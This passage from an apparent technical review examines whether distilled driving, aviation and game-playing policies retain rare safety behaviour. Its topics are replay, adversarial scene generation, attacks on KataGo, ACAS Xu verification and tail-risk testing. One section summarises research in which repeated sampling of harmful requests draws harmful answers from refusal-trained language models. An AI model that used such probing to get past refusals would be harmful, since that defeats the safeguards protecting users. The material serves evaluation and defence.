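In CLEAR's experiments, replay prevented most of the forgetting, and copying removed much of what remained. But each task filled a third of the training and returned in every cycle, so none of them was rare. CLEAR reserves a fixed half of each batch for old experience in general. If one old experience in 10,000 were an emergency, and the new half of the batch contained none, emergencies would make up one training example in 20,000.

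Copying also preserves whatever the agent used to do, including its mistakes. A distilled student has a better target, because the planner's action in a stored emergency stays the same however much the student changes. In DQN, the target for a stored experience depends partly on the network's current estimates, which may have drifted. Replay may therefore work better for distilled students than these experiments suggest, as long as the planner's labels were right.

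### Replaying rare successes

Language models can also lose skills while practising. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on fixed sets of logic, mathematics and coding problems. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of 16 about 85% of the time. A skill that weakens slightly may therefore get almost no further training.

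To test whether the changing data caused the forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the correct answers from such training runs. They trained fresh copies of the starting model on these answers, either in their original order or shuffled, so that only the order differed. They measured forgetting on each test problem as the difference between the model's best success rate so far and its current one. Average forgetting was higher with the original order in all six settings. In one coding test, it was 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 after shuffling.

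Shuffling isn't possible while a model is still producing the data, so the researchers used replay instead. They stored the model's correct answers and added a loss for failing to reproduce them, with a fixed weight of 0.1. Within that replay, they chose each problem with a probability proportional to

$$(1 - \tilde{p})\,c$$

where p̃ is the model's latest recorded success rate on the problem. The factor c drops to zero when the problem is replayed and climbs back to 1 over one pass through the training data. It keeps the program from returning again and again to a problem whose recorded rate is low but out of date.

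Replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. The exception was a number puzzle, where the model had stopped improving early under standard training and had little to forget. Replay raised accuracy on the puzzle from 31.8% to 58.6%. The table shows mathematics results for the largest model tested, which has eight billion parameters and had an accuracy of 23.7% before training.

| | Standard training | With replay |
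|---|---|---|
| Gains, measured at each problem's best point | 28.2 | 22.1 |
| Losses since that point | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Final accuracy | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | 68.8% | 75.5% |

Standard training improved the model's final accuracy by 10.7 points, but a developer who looked only at that result would miss the 17.5 points the model had lost during training. The last row also began higher, at 77.3%, so standard training improved the typical answer while losing solutions the model had found only occasionally.

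Shen and colleagues also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model. On mathematics, the penalty allowed more forgetting than replay did, and it cannot directly protect skills that the model learns later. It might suit a distilled student that could already brake before its updates began, though a strong penalty would also limit what the student could learn from those updates.

This is good evidence that replay can protect fragile skills, but only the model's successes on some problems were rare. The problems themselves appeared in training as often as the others, and failing one was no worse than failing any other. The method also stores successes, which for a student policy learning to drive would be emergencies in which the planner braked in time. A recording of a crash would be less useful unless the planner had gone back and labelled the moments when braking could still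 have prevented it.

### Which rule each experiment tested

The experiments differ in what is replayed and how it is selected, so their results are not all evidence about the same method. The table omits Saunders and colleagues because they tested whether forgetting occurs but did not try replay.

| Experiment | What it replayed | How it chose | Separate count of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton and colleagues, fear model | States before a catastrophe, to a second network | Fixed share of one half | Yes |
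| Lipton and colleagues, ordinary replay | Catastrophic states, to the agent | Extra sampling of known dangers | No figures |
| Ferguson and Law | Starts of failed episodes | Fixed probability | No |
| Isele and Cosgun | Earlier junctions | Four rules for storage, one based on error | No, collisions and timeouts together |
| Fedus and colleagues | Past play | Current error, or uniform sampling | No |
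| Rolnick and colleagues | Past experience of any kind | Fixed share, usually one half, with no share for dangers | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Correct answers | Fixed weight for replay, then recent failure rate | No |

No study in this group reserved a fixed share of a policy's own training for the moments before a catastrophe and then counted catastrophes. The ordinary replay that Lipton and colleagues tried comes closest, but it used the catastrophic states themselves, when it may already be too late to act.

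A direct test would take a distilled student that already brakes in emergencies and train three copies of it further on uneventful driving. The first copy would get no replay, and the second would get replay that favours examples with the highest current error. The third would have 5% of every batch reserved for the few seconds before each recorded emergency, with the planner's actions as labels. Engineers would regularly save each copy and run it through simulated emergencies, counting crashes and needless stops separately. Some of those emergencies should be absent from the replay data, because a student can brake correctly in every recorded case and still fail in a new one.

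## Whether generated failure cases protect against failures not yet seen

Replay can only train a student on recorded dangers. If the 100 braking states all come from stops behind stalled lorries, replaying them will never expose the student to a mattress on the road. A simulator can vary a recorded danger and let the student act in it, and a search program can look for situations in which the student fails. How much these generated cases protect against unseen failures depends on how far the student generalises from them. It may handle only the scenes it trained on, or also new scenes of the same type, or even a type of danger that was not in its training.

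### Adding a reward to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, using Bronstein and colleagues' difficulty score to pick out hard scenes. It combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which penalised the policy for getting too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The reward could be this simple because imitation taught the rest of driving.

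The table compares policies trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. Closed-loop imitation trains a policy in simulation so that its whole drives resemble the expert's. A failure means the car collides or leaves the road.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes (%) | Failures, all test scenes (%) | Progress relative to expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
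| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.59 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation. Over all test scenes it did no better, and it made less progress.

The other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so a policy trained there could learn little about negotiating with traffic. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy. In 15 of them, another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording.

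### Rebuilding and varying recorded dangers

*World Engine* (2026) describes a system in which the surrounding traffic can react. It improves a driving network that has already learned by imitation, in four steps:

1. The network plans a path for each recorded scene, and a simple simulator checks whether that path would hit something or leave the road. In the main experiment, this flagged 5,340 scenes, about a tenth of the training set.
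2. The system rebuilds each flagged scene in three dimensions from the camera and laser recordings. It can then move the vehicles and produce the images that the car's cameras would see from a new position.
3. A diffusion model generates new behaviour for the other road users. Engineers can steer it towards an event such as a sudden cut-in, and one recorded scene can yield hundreds of variations.
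4. The network drives in these scenes and learns from the results by reinforcement learning, mainly from moments when it failed or nearly failed.

The last step also has to preserve ordinary driving. The network trains on a mixture of recorded and generated scenes to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

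where R is the total reward for safety, comfort and progress, and o is what the network observes. The KL term, like CLEAR's copying loss, penalises the network for moving away from earlier behaviour, here that of the original network π_ref, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

*Unleashing Generalization of End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Controllable Long Video Generation* (2024) reports that training directly on generated failure scenes fixed the chosen failures but made the network worse at cases it had previously handled. The researchers then mixed the generated scenes with the full training set.

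*World Engine* tested its network on 288 failure-prone scenes from recordings the network had not trained on. Each scene lasted four seconds, and the network succeeded if it neither crashed nor left the road. The driving score in the table also counts progress and safety margins.

| Further training | Success (%) | Progress score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recordings | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
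| Recordings of the flagged scenes | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Rebuilt scenes, replayed behaviour | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Rebuilt scenes, network drives, no generated traffic behaviour | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full system | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full system cut failures from 26.3% to 11.1%. Training on the recorded dangers alone did not reduce failures, although it improved the paths the network planned on recorded images of rare scenes. This is further reason to doubt that replaying recordings is enough.

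Some of the added safety came from caution. With replayed behaviour in the rebuilt scenes, the network succeeded almost as often as it did with the full system, but its progress score fell by nearly a third. Adding generated traffic behaviour raised success from 78.0% to 88.9% but lowered progress. The full system still made slightly more progress than the original network, so driving less does not fully explain its added safety.

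The researchers also estimated how much ordinary data would have had the same effect. They trained the original network on about 50,000 scenes. After further training with World Engine, it outperformed a network trained by imitation on twice as many. Extending the trend, they estimate that matching the improvement in closed-loop driving would take about ten times as much ordinary data (a figure caption gives 14 times). This estimate is much less certain than the direct comparison, because the largest dataset they tried was only twice the original size.

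A larger test used Huawei's driving system, whose network had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. The researchers trained it further on one million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In simulation, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in scenes and by 13–20% in ordinary scenes. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenes fell by only 15.8%. The researchers acknowledge that their traffic model imitates these road users less well, which may explain the smaller drop. In about 200 kilometres of driving in Shanghai, the original network needed one safety intervention and the retrained one needed none, but a difference of one event could easily be due to chance.

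World Engine can only find types of danger that appear somewhere in the recordings. The researchers would like to repeat the process, looking for new failures after each round of training, but repeated rounds tended to destabilise their smaller network, which has 58 million parameters. They suspect it was too small to absorb the corrections without disturbing what it had already learned.

### Fifty scenes designed to defeat one network

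Researchers can also use search to design a dangerous encounter instead of varying a recorded one. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, did this for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two networks that turn camera images into a planned path. They first examined why the networks crashed in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts another vehicle on or near the car's route. In about 96% of the crashes, the network had detected the other vehicle but failed to avoid it. They therefore focused on the planning head, the part of the network that chooses the path.

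Searching against the whole network would have been too slow. Each scene takes about 1.4 hours of processor time to render as video, and one search might need 60 attempts. Seyam and colleagues instead distilled each network into a cheap stand-in. They copied its planning head unchanged and put a small adapter in front of it. The adapter takes the exact positions of vehicles and lanes, b, and learns to produce the features c that the network would have extracted from images. Its training loss is

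$$L = \lVert A(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert f(A(b)) - \tau \rVert^2$$

where A is the adapter, f is the copied planning head and τ is the path the full network chose. The search for 50 scenes then took about 30 hours of processor time per network, compared with an estimated 4,300 hours with the full network and video.

The method produces training scenes as follows:

1. The search adjusts the acceleration and steering of one other vehicle to bring it into the path the stand-in plans. It penalises unrealistic movements and leaving the road.
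2. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, it sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by approach angle and timing, and keeps the closest encounter in each cell. It then selects one attack for each original scene.
3. A separate search looks for the escape path that stays furthest from the attacker. If no path clears it by four metres after a one-second reaction delay, the method discards the scene. This removed 15% of the attacks.
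4. The method renders the remaining scenes as video, and the full network learns to follow the escape path. Ordinary driving makes up about 86% of the training examples.

Zhong and colleagues found that PDM-Lite's labels sometimes led to a crash. The escape search addresses this problem by checking, for each label, that the student could have avoided the collision.

Seyam and colleagues compared their method of generating 50 scenes with three others. The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs.

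| Training scenes | SparseDrive (%) | DiffusionDrive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recovery from a displaced position | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted obstacles and oncoming vehicles | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Near misses designed without a target network | 19.1 | 38.8 |
| Attacks designed for the other network | 15.7 | 30.8 |
| Attacks designed for this network | 12.2 | 19.2 |

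Training on attacks designed for the network itself mattered much more for DiffusionDrive than for SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 points of its 18.3-point improvement when it trained on attacks made for SparseDrive, while SparseDrive kept 12.3 of 15.8 points in the reverse case. The attacks made for SparseDrive helped DiffusionDrive no more than scripted scenes labelled with their own escape paths did, as its collision rate was 30.8% after training on either.

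This matters for distillation because a planner and its student may fail in different scenes. Scenes where the planner or an earlier version of the student failed may miss many of the current student's weaknesses. The experiment used only two networks, so it can't establish how large this effect usually is.

The stand-in is itself a distilled student, and it lost much of the rare behaviour of its teacher, the full network. On ordinary recordings, its paths differed from the full network's by about as much as the full network's differed from the human driver's. But it reproduced only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so a search that relies on it can miss failures of the full network.

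One result suggests some protection beyond the types of attack used in training. The search found mostly cut-ins for DiffusionDrive and almost no head-on threats, yet the network's score in NeuroNCAP's oncoming-vehicle scenes rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5. Those scenes remained its hardest, and every training and test scene involved a single threatening vehicle. None of the generated scenes included a pedestrian or cyclist.

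### When the failure generator is distilled

Engineers may also want to generate possible failures while a car is driving, so that its planner can avoid them. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) studies a car crossing a simulated junction as another vehicle approaches. The researchers trained a diffusion model to generate sequences of errors in the car's sensor that would cause a collision, then distilled the model's 1,000 denoising steps into one. The original model took 25 seconds to generate 1,000 samples, and the distilled model took 0.28 seconds.

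To find out what the student had lost, they ran about 800 million random simulations over three weeks and collected some 5,000 collisions. They then measured coverage, which is how much of the variety in those collisions the generated collisions captured, from 0 to 1. The collision rate in the table is the share of generated error sequences that caused a crash.

| Other vehicle comes from | Teacher's coverage | Student's coverage | Teacher's collision rate (%) | Student's collision rate (%) |
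|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| West | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| North | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| South | 0.80 | 0.74 | 21.3 | 26.7 |

The student covered a narrower variety of failures than the teacher in all four cases. The loss was largest for vehicles from the north, where the student caused collisions almost five times as often as the teacher but covered less than a quarter as much of their variety. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer suggest that it had concentrated on a smaller set of likely failures. An engineer who measured only the collision rate would think the student was better than the teacher.

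Imbalanced data had already caused a problem before distillation. The researchers first tried to train one generator for all four directions, but failures involving vehicles from the north dominated the data, and the model missed the others. They solved this by training a separate generator for each direction.

Despite these gaps, a planner that used the distilled generator's samples to avoid possible collisions crashed in 11 of 130,000 simulations, compared with 29 for a standard car-following controller. The test used the same junction and model of the other driver as the generator's training, so it shows protection only against random variations of a known danger. It also does not show how many of the 11 crashes were of kinds the generator had failed to produce.

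### New opponents in Go

Go allows a harder test of generalisation, because researchers can repair a program and then train a new opponent to look for remaining weaknesses. They did this with KataGo after the original attack on it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the opponent trained for that attack, called an adversary, won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. The adversary lost to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by creating ring-shaped groups of stones whose safety KataGo misjudged.

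Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Known positions.** KataGo's developers had begun a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack worked.
- **Repeated attack and repair.** Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary, trained KataGo against it, and continued for nine rounds. In each repair, 18% of the games were against the latest adversary.
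- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

Training against known attacks worked well on those attacks. The version trained on known positions never lost to the original adversary. With modest search, the version trained over nine rounds lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had already met. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

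| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91 |
| Known positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| Known positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
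| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The first two rows describe different adversaries. The one that won 91% of games exploited a new kind of weakness, while the others found new versions of the original weakness. Human players find these versions much alike and equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular shapes without learning the general idea behind them.

The defences made attacks harder. More search reduced the separately trained adversary's success from 81% to 4%. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that the adversary with a 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But some attacks still succeeded at that level of search, and training them usually took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program.

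The transformer's losses show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always plays a copy of itself may have little reason to explore positions that expose the weakness. They propose training against a wider range of opponents and developing faster ways to generate attacks, since finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

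A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has since given better results. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that this network reduced the original adversary's success from 70.4% to 23.9% in a set of 24 games with ring-shaped patterns. A later version of the paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), reports that the network's error in recognising these patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07. The earlier defences lacked this better recognition of the general pattern. But the original adversary had learned to beat a different network, and Tseng and colleagues' results show how much a new adversary can change the outcome.

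Drivers in ordinary traffic do not search for a student's weaknesses as a Go adversary does. A driving policy could have a flaw that an adversary would exploit in every encounter but that ordinary traffic would almost never trigger in a single car. The win rates in Go therefore show that weaknesses remain, but give little indication of how often they would cause harm on the road. A large fleet, though, will eventually encounter even a situation that arises once in a billion miles.

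### How new the test cases were

The driving improvements are mostly evidence about new scenes with familiar types of danger. The table lists what each test shared with training and what it changed.

| Study | Shared with training | New in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitation Is Not Enough* | City, simulator, way of choosing hard scenes | Individual scenes | 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenes than closed-loop imitation |
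| *World Engine* | Simulator, general types of danger | Individual scenes | Failures fell from 26.3% to 11.1% |
| Seyam and colleagues | A single threatening vehicle | Scenes, simulator and some types of approach | Collisions fell by about half |
| Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer | Junction, model of the other driver | Random starting conditions | 11 collisions instead of 29 |
| Tseng and colleagues, known adversaries | The adversary | Individual games | Few or no losses with enough search |
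| Tseng and colleagues, new adversaries | The game, usually the general weakness | An adversary trained after the repair | Losses from 4% to 91% |

These driving results go beyond memorising repaired cases, which is valuable because many real emergencies will resemble earlier ones. There is much less evidence of protection against unfamiliar types of danger. The best evidence in driving is DiffusionDrive's improvement against oncoming vehicles, but in Go, where researchers looked hardest for new failures, they kept finding them.

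A similar search would be practical in driving. Seyam and colleagues could distil a new stand-in from each repaired network and search for attacks again, with each search taking about 30 hours of processor time. They do not report doing this, so it is unclear whether the repaired networks have fewer weaknesses or just different ones.

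## Whether tests can show that rare behaviour survived

A student can pass every test its engineers thought of and still fail in a new situation, as the repaired Go programs did. The value of a clean test record depends on how many trials it covers and how closely they resemble real use.

Suppose a student fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

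$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If n trials produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 100 emergency stops without a failure support a rate below about 3%. Supporting a rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, or 57 years of continuous driving if each trial lasts a minute. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 47 million trials to support the same claim.

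Twenty recorded states from one emergency stop are closer to one trial than to twenty. Trials also lose their value as evidence once engineers have used them for repairs. If engineers fix each failure and rerun the same test, they will eventually see no failures, whatever the student would do in new scenes. The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test, so if the simulator never puts a mattress on the road, thirty million trials without a failure provide no evidence about how the student would handle one.

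Engineers need far fewer trials if they test emergencies directly. In the braking example, one state in 10,000 is an emergency. To keep missed stops below one in ten million states, the student may miss up to one emergency in 1,000. If it handled 3,000 independent emergencies without a miss, that would support the claim that it meets this limit. This method depends on a sound estimate of how often emergencies occur, and on test emergencies that are as varied as real ones.

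### Working backwards from a collision

In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the final compressed ACAS Xu networks had no more near mid-air collisions than the table they copied. The test was demanding, but simulations cover only a sample of possible encounters.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward from collisions to the situations that lead to them. They tested 45 networks widely used as a benchmark for verification methods. These networks divide the work in the same way as Julian and colleagues' small networks, but have 50 units per layer instead of 45.

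Bak and Tran assumed ideal conditions. The sensors are perfect, the uncrewed aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Noise or a slow response therefore cannot explain a failure. Their method has five steps:

1. The program divides all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds, headings, previous advisory and vertical movement.
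2. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. It runs the networks on those earlier states and discards the ones where they would have issued a different advisory.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, going back one second at a time. If no states remain, nothing leads to that group of near collisions. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, the program has found a complete route to a near collision.
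5. It replays that route forwards with the original networks.

There are infinitely many possible states, so in step 3 the program rounds them to points on a grid. The search is therefore exhaustive only for a version of the system that rounds its inputs, which is why step 5's replay is needed. If a route leads to a near collision only with rounding, the program makes the grid finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded version is safe or a failure of the original networks.

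The search usually found a failure within a minute, and the original networks failed as well. In one case, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second came up behind an aircraft flying at 114. The slower aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path. Their starting positions and speeds imply that they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. But the networks ordered a right turn when the intruder was still more than 54,000 feet away, and kept ordering right turns for nearly a minute. This took the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. Bak and Tran note that a system can reduce the total number of near collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

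In another failure, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the near collision, as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the bearing input jumps from −180° to 180°. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

### What random simulation missed

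Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two classes, one with both aircraft at the same altitude and one with them converging vertically. The last two columns give the highest speed of the uncrewed aircraft among the failures each method found.

| Class of encounter | Failures per 1.5 million runs | Approximate rate | Top speed, random runs (ft/s) | Top speed, backward search (ft/s) |
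|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 17.07 | 1 in 88,000 | 452 | 882 |
| Converging vertically | 0.07 | 1 in 21 million | 343 | 964 |

For converging aircraft, a batch of 1.5 million runs would contain no failures about 93% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 64 million runs. Random simulation also found no failures at the higher speeds, where the backward search found some. Bak and Tran sampled speeds and angles evenly from the whole operating range, so these rates do not estimate how often the networks would fail in flight.

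Julian and colleagues' simulations had well over a thousand near collisions, so a few more caused by failures like these would have been hard to notice.

### Where a proof was possible

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the uncrewed aircraft to high speeds. For speeds of 1,000–1,200 feet per second, the program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved the rounded version safe against intruders at any speed up to 1,200. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and the original networks had a near collision at 964. The proof therefore covers only a small part of the operating range, which starts at 100 feet per second, and applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, as the safety nets do.

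Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had earlier proved two simpler systems safe, one that issues turns and one that issues climbs and descents. They calculated forwards in time and bounded every position the aircraft could reach, which let them account for slow pilots, sensor errors and intruders that manoeuvre within limits. However, the turning system had fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, so it avoided the speed differences behind many of the later failures. The climb and descent networks matched their table's advisory in only 94.9% of states, so a student can disagree with its teacher fairly often and still be safe under a proof's assumptions.

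Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight. This makes the failures more serious, because the networks failed in an easy case, but it also makes the limited proof less reassuring. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop this assumption for the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. They model an encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and prove conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. They do not verify the full system directly, because its main table produces at least half a trillion cases.

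### Whether distillation caused the failures

Bak and Tran did not run the same test on the original table, so their results cannot show that distillation caused the failures. The table might produce the same turn commands in the tail chase, in which case the networks copied its behaviour correctly. Formal analyses of early ACAS X tables found situations in which following the table's advice could lead to a near collision. The jump in the bearing input looks more like a flaw in the networks, because a table can store the same scores for −180° and 180°, but only a test of the table could confirm this.

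That test should be feasible for anyone with the right version of the table, because the backward search only has to run the controller on a finite list of inputs, and a table is already such a list. An even easier first step would be to replay the known failures with the table in control. If the table avoids the near collision, distillation lost something; otherwise, the planning needs to improve.

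### Learning where to look for failures

The backward search needs an exact model of how the aircraft move and a controller with few inputs, and a car that drives from camera images has neither. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict where failures are likely. In one of their tests, an agent had to keep a simulated humanoid body standing. The typical trained agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so testers would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent needed for training.

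The agent fell too rarely to train a predictor of falls, so Uesato and colleagues trained one on episodes from earlier versions of the agent, which fell far more often. The predictor estimates the probability of a fall from the body's starting position and the stage of training. They then drew 10,000 random starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The typical number of episodes before a fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. On a simulated race track, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, the number dropped from 1,000 to 5.

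They also tried rerunning the starting positions that had caused falls during training. Finding a fall this way typically took about 10,000 episodes. One of the five humanoid agents never fell in these reruns because it had learned to handle all of those positions, but it still fell from others.

A guided search oversamples danger, so the share of its episodes that end in failure is much higher than the natural failure rate. Importance weights correct for this:

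$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here P(x) is the natural probability of starting position x, Q(x) is its probability under the guided sampling, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Full correction was a drawback in training because it removed the extra emphasis on emergencies, but engineers need it in testing because they want to know the natural failure rate. For the humanoid, estimating that rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

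These estimates can also help engineers choose between saved versions of a policy. Of 50 versions of a humanoid agent, 36 had no falls in random testing, so random testing could not rank them. Choosing by the guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as choosing by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so choosing the last version would have been a poor rule.

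The main assumption is that weaker versions fail in related ways. This may not hold for a student that learned to brake and later forgot, because its new failures may not resemble its early ones. If the predictor underestimates the risk in some kind of scene, the search will seldom select such scenes, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low.

### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

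A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next will be safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also estimated the probability of a harmful answer with 10–20 times fewer samples, by drawing answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweighting them.

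Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that a small test would miss. A single answer is either a pass or a failure. But a question with a 1% chance of a harmful answer is a warning even if the first answer is safe. They measure this probability for every question in a test set and extrapolate how high it will go in a larger set. Let p be the probability that one question in n exceeds. For large n, their method assumes that

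$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b, \qquad \psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

They fit the constants a and b to the ten riskiest questions in the test set.

Under the formula, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If one question in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%, then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, one question in 10,000 has a failure probability above about 4.6%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above about 13%.

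Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability, among 90,000 questions, that a model would reveal dangerous information. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. They tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set.

The method assumes that questions asked in deployment come from the same distribution as the test questions, but an attacker may change tactics. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Only ten questions determine the forecast, so an unrepresentative test set can also make it inaccurate.

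The same approach might work for a driving student that assigns a probability to each action. Engineers could record the probability it assigns to not braking in 1,000 emergencies, then forecast how often that probability would exceed 50% in 100,000 emergencies. Jones and colleagues tested only language models, so engineers would first have to check that the pattern holds for driving.

### Why a retained score is not enough

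Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation studies usually report what the student kept and seldom what it lost. Two models can get the same score and still behave differently in situations that the score barely covers. A typical study shows that the student roughly matches the teacher on the main score, but the student may still be worse at other things that matter in use, even though readers assume that it matches the teacher there too.

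Wang therefore proposes measuring the loss of each important ability separately:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_c}\left[d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\, \phi_c(S,x)\big)\right]$$

D_c is the set of situations that test the ability, φ_c is the behaviour to observe there, and d_c measures how far the two models differ. For emergency braking, D_c would consist of emergencies, φ_c would record whether the car brakes, and d_c would be 1 if the planner and student differ and 0 if they agree. Student A, which never brakes in an emergency, agrees with its planner in 99.99% of all states, but its loss on braking is 1, the highest possible value.

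In Wang's example from models of computer code, a testing method called MetaCompress found behavioural differences of up to 62% between teachers and students that accuracy tests had missed.

In April 2026, Wang proposed that every distillation study include an eight-item Distillation Loss Statement. The right-hand column shows how engineers might complete one for a braking student.

| Item | Example entry |
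|---|---|
| Deployment context | City driving without a human driver |
| Primary metric | Agreement with the planner on recorded states |
| Critical abilities beyond that metric | Emergency braking, and driving on past harmless objects |
| Preservation targets | The planner's actions in emergencies and look-alike scenes |
| Stress distributions | Simulated emergencies absent from training |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | More crashes with debris on the road; snow not tested |
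| Accepted losses or intended divergences | Slightly rougher steering |
| Deployment implication | No driving in snow; debris failures need repair first |

Wang answers the objection that distillation always loses something by saying that this is a reason to name the important losses. The statement separates harmful losses from intended changes, since a student may also differ from its teacher because it corrects a mistake. It sets no general limit on acceptable losses, because the same loss can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

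A more serious weakness is that engineers can report only the losses they think to look for. A statement for the ACAS Xu networks could have covered near collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversed advisories and still missed the tail chase, so such a statement works best alongside a search for unexpected failures.

### A worked test plan

Suppose engineers want to know whether a driving student has kept its planner's emergency behaviour. They could proceed as follows:

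1. Before testing, they list the types of danger, estimate how often each occurs and define what counts as a failure. They include harmless scenes that look dangerous, where a needless stop is the failure.
2. They simulate 3,000 varied scenes of each type, none of which appeared in training or replay.
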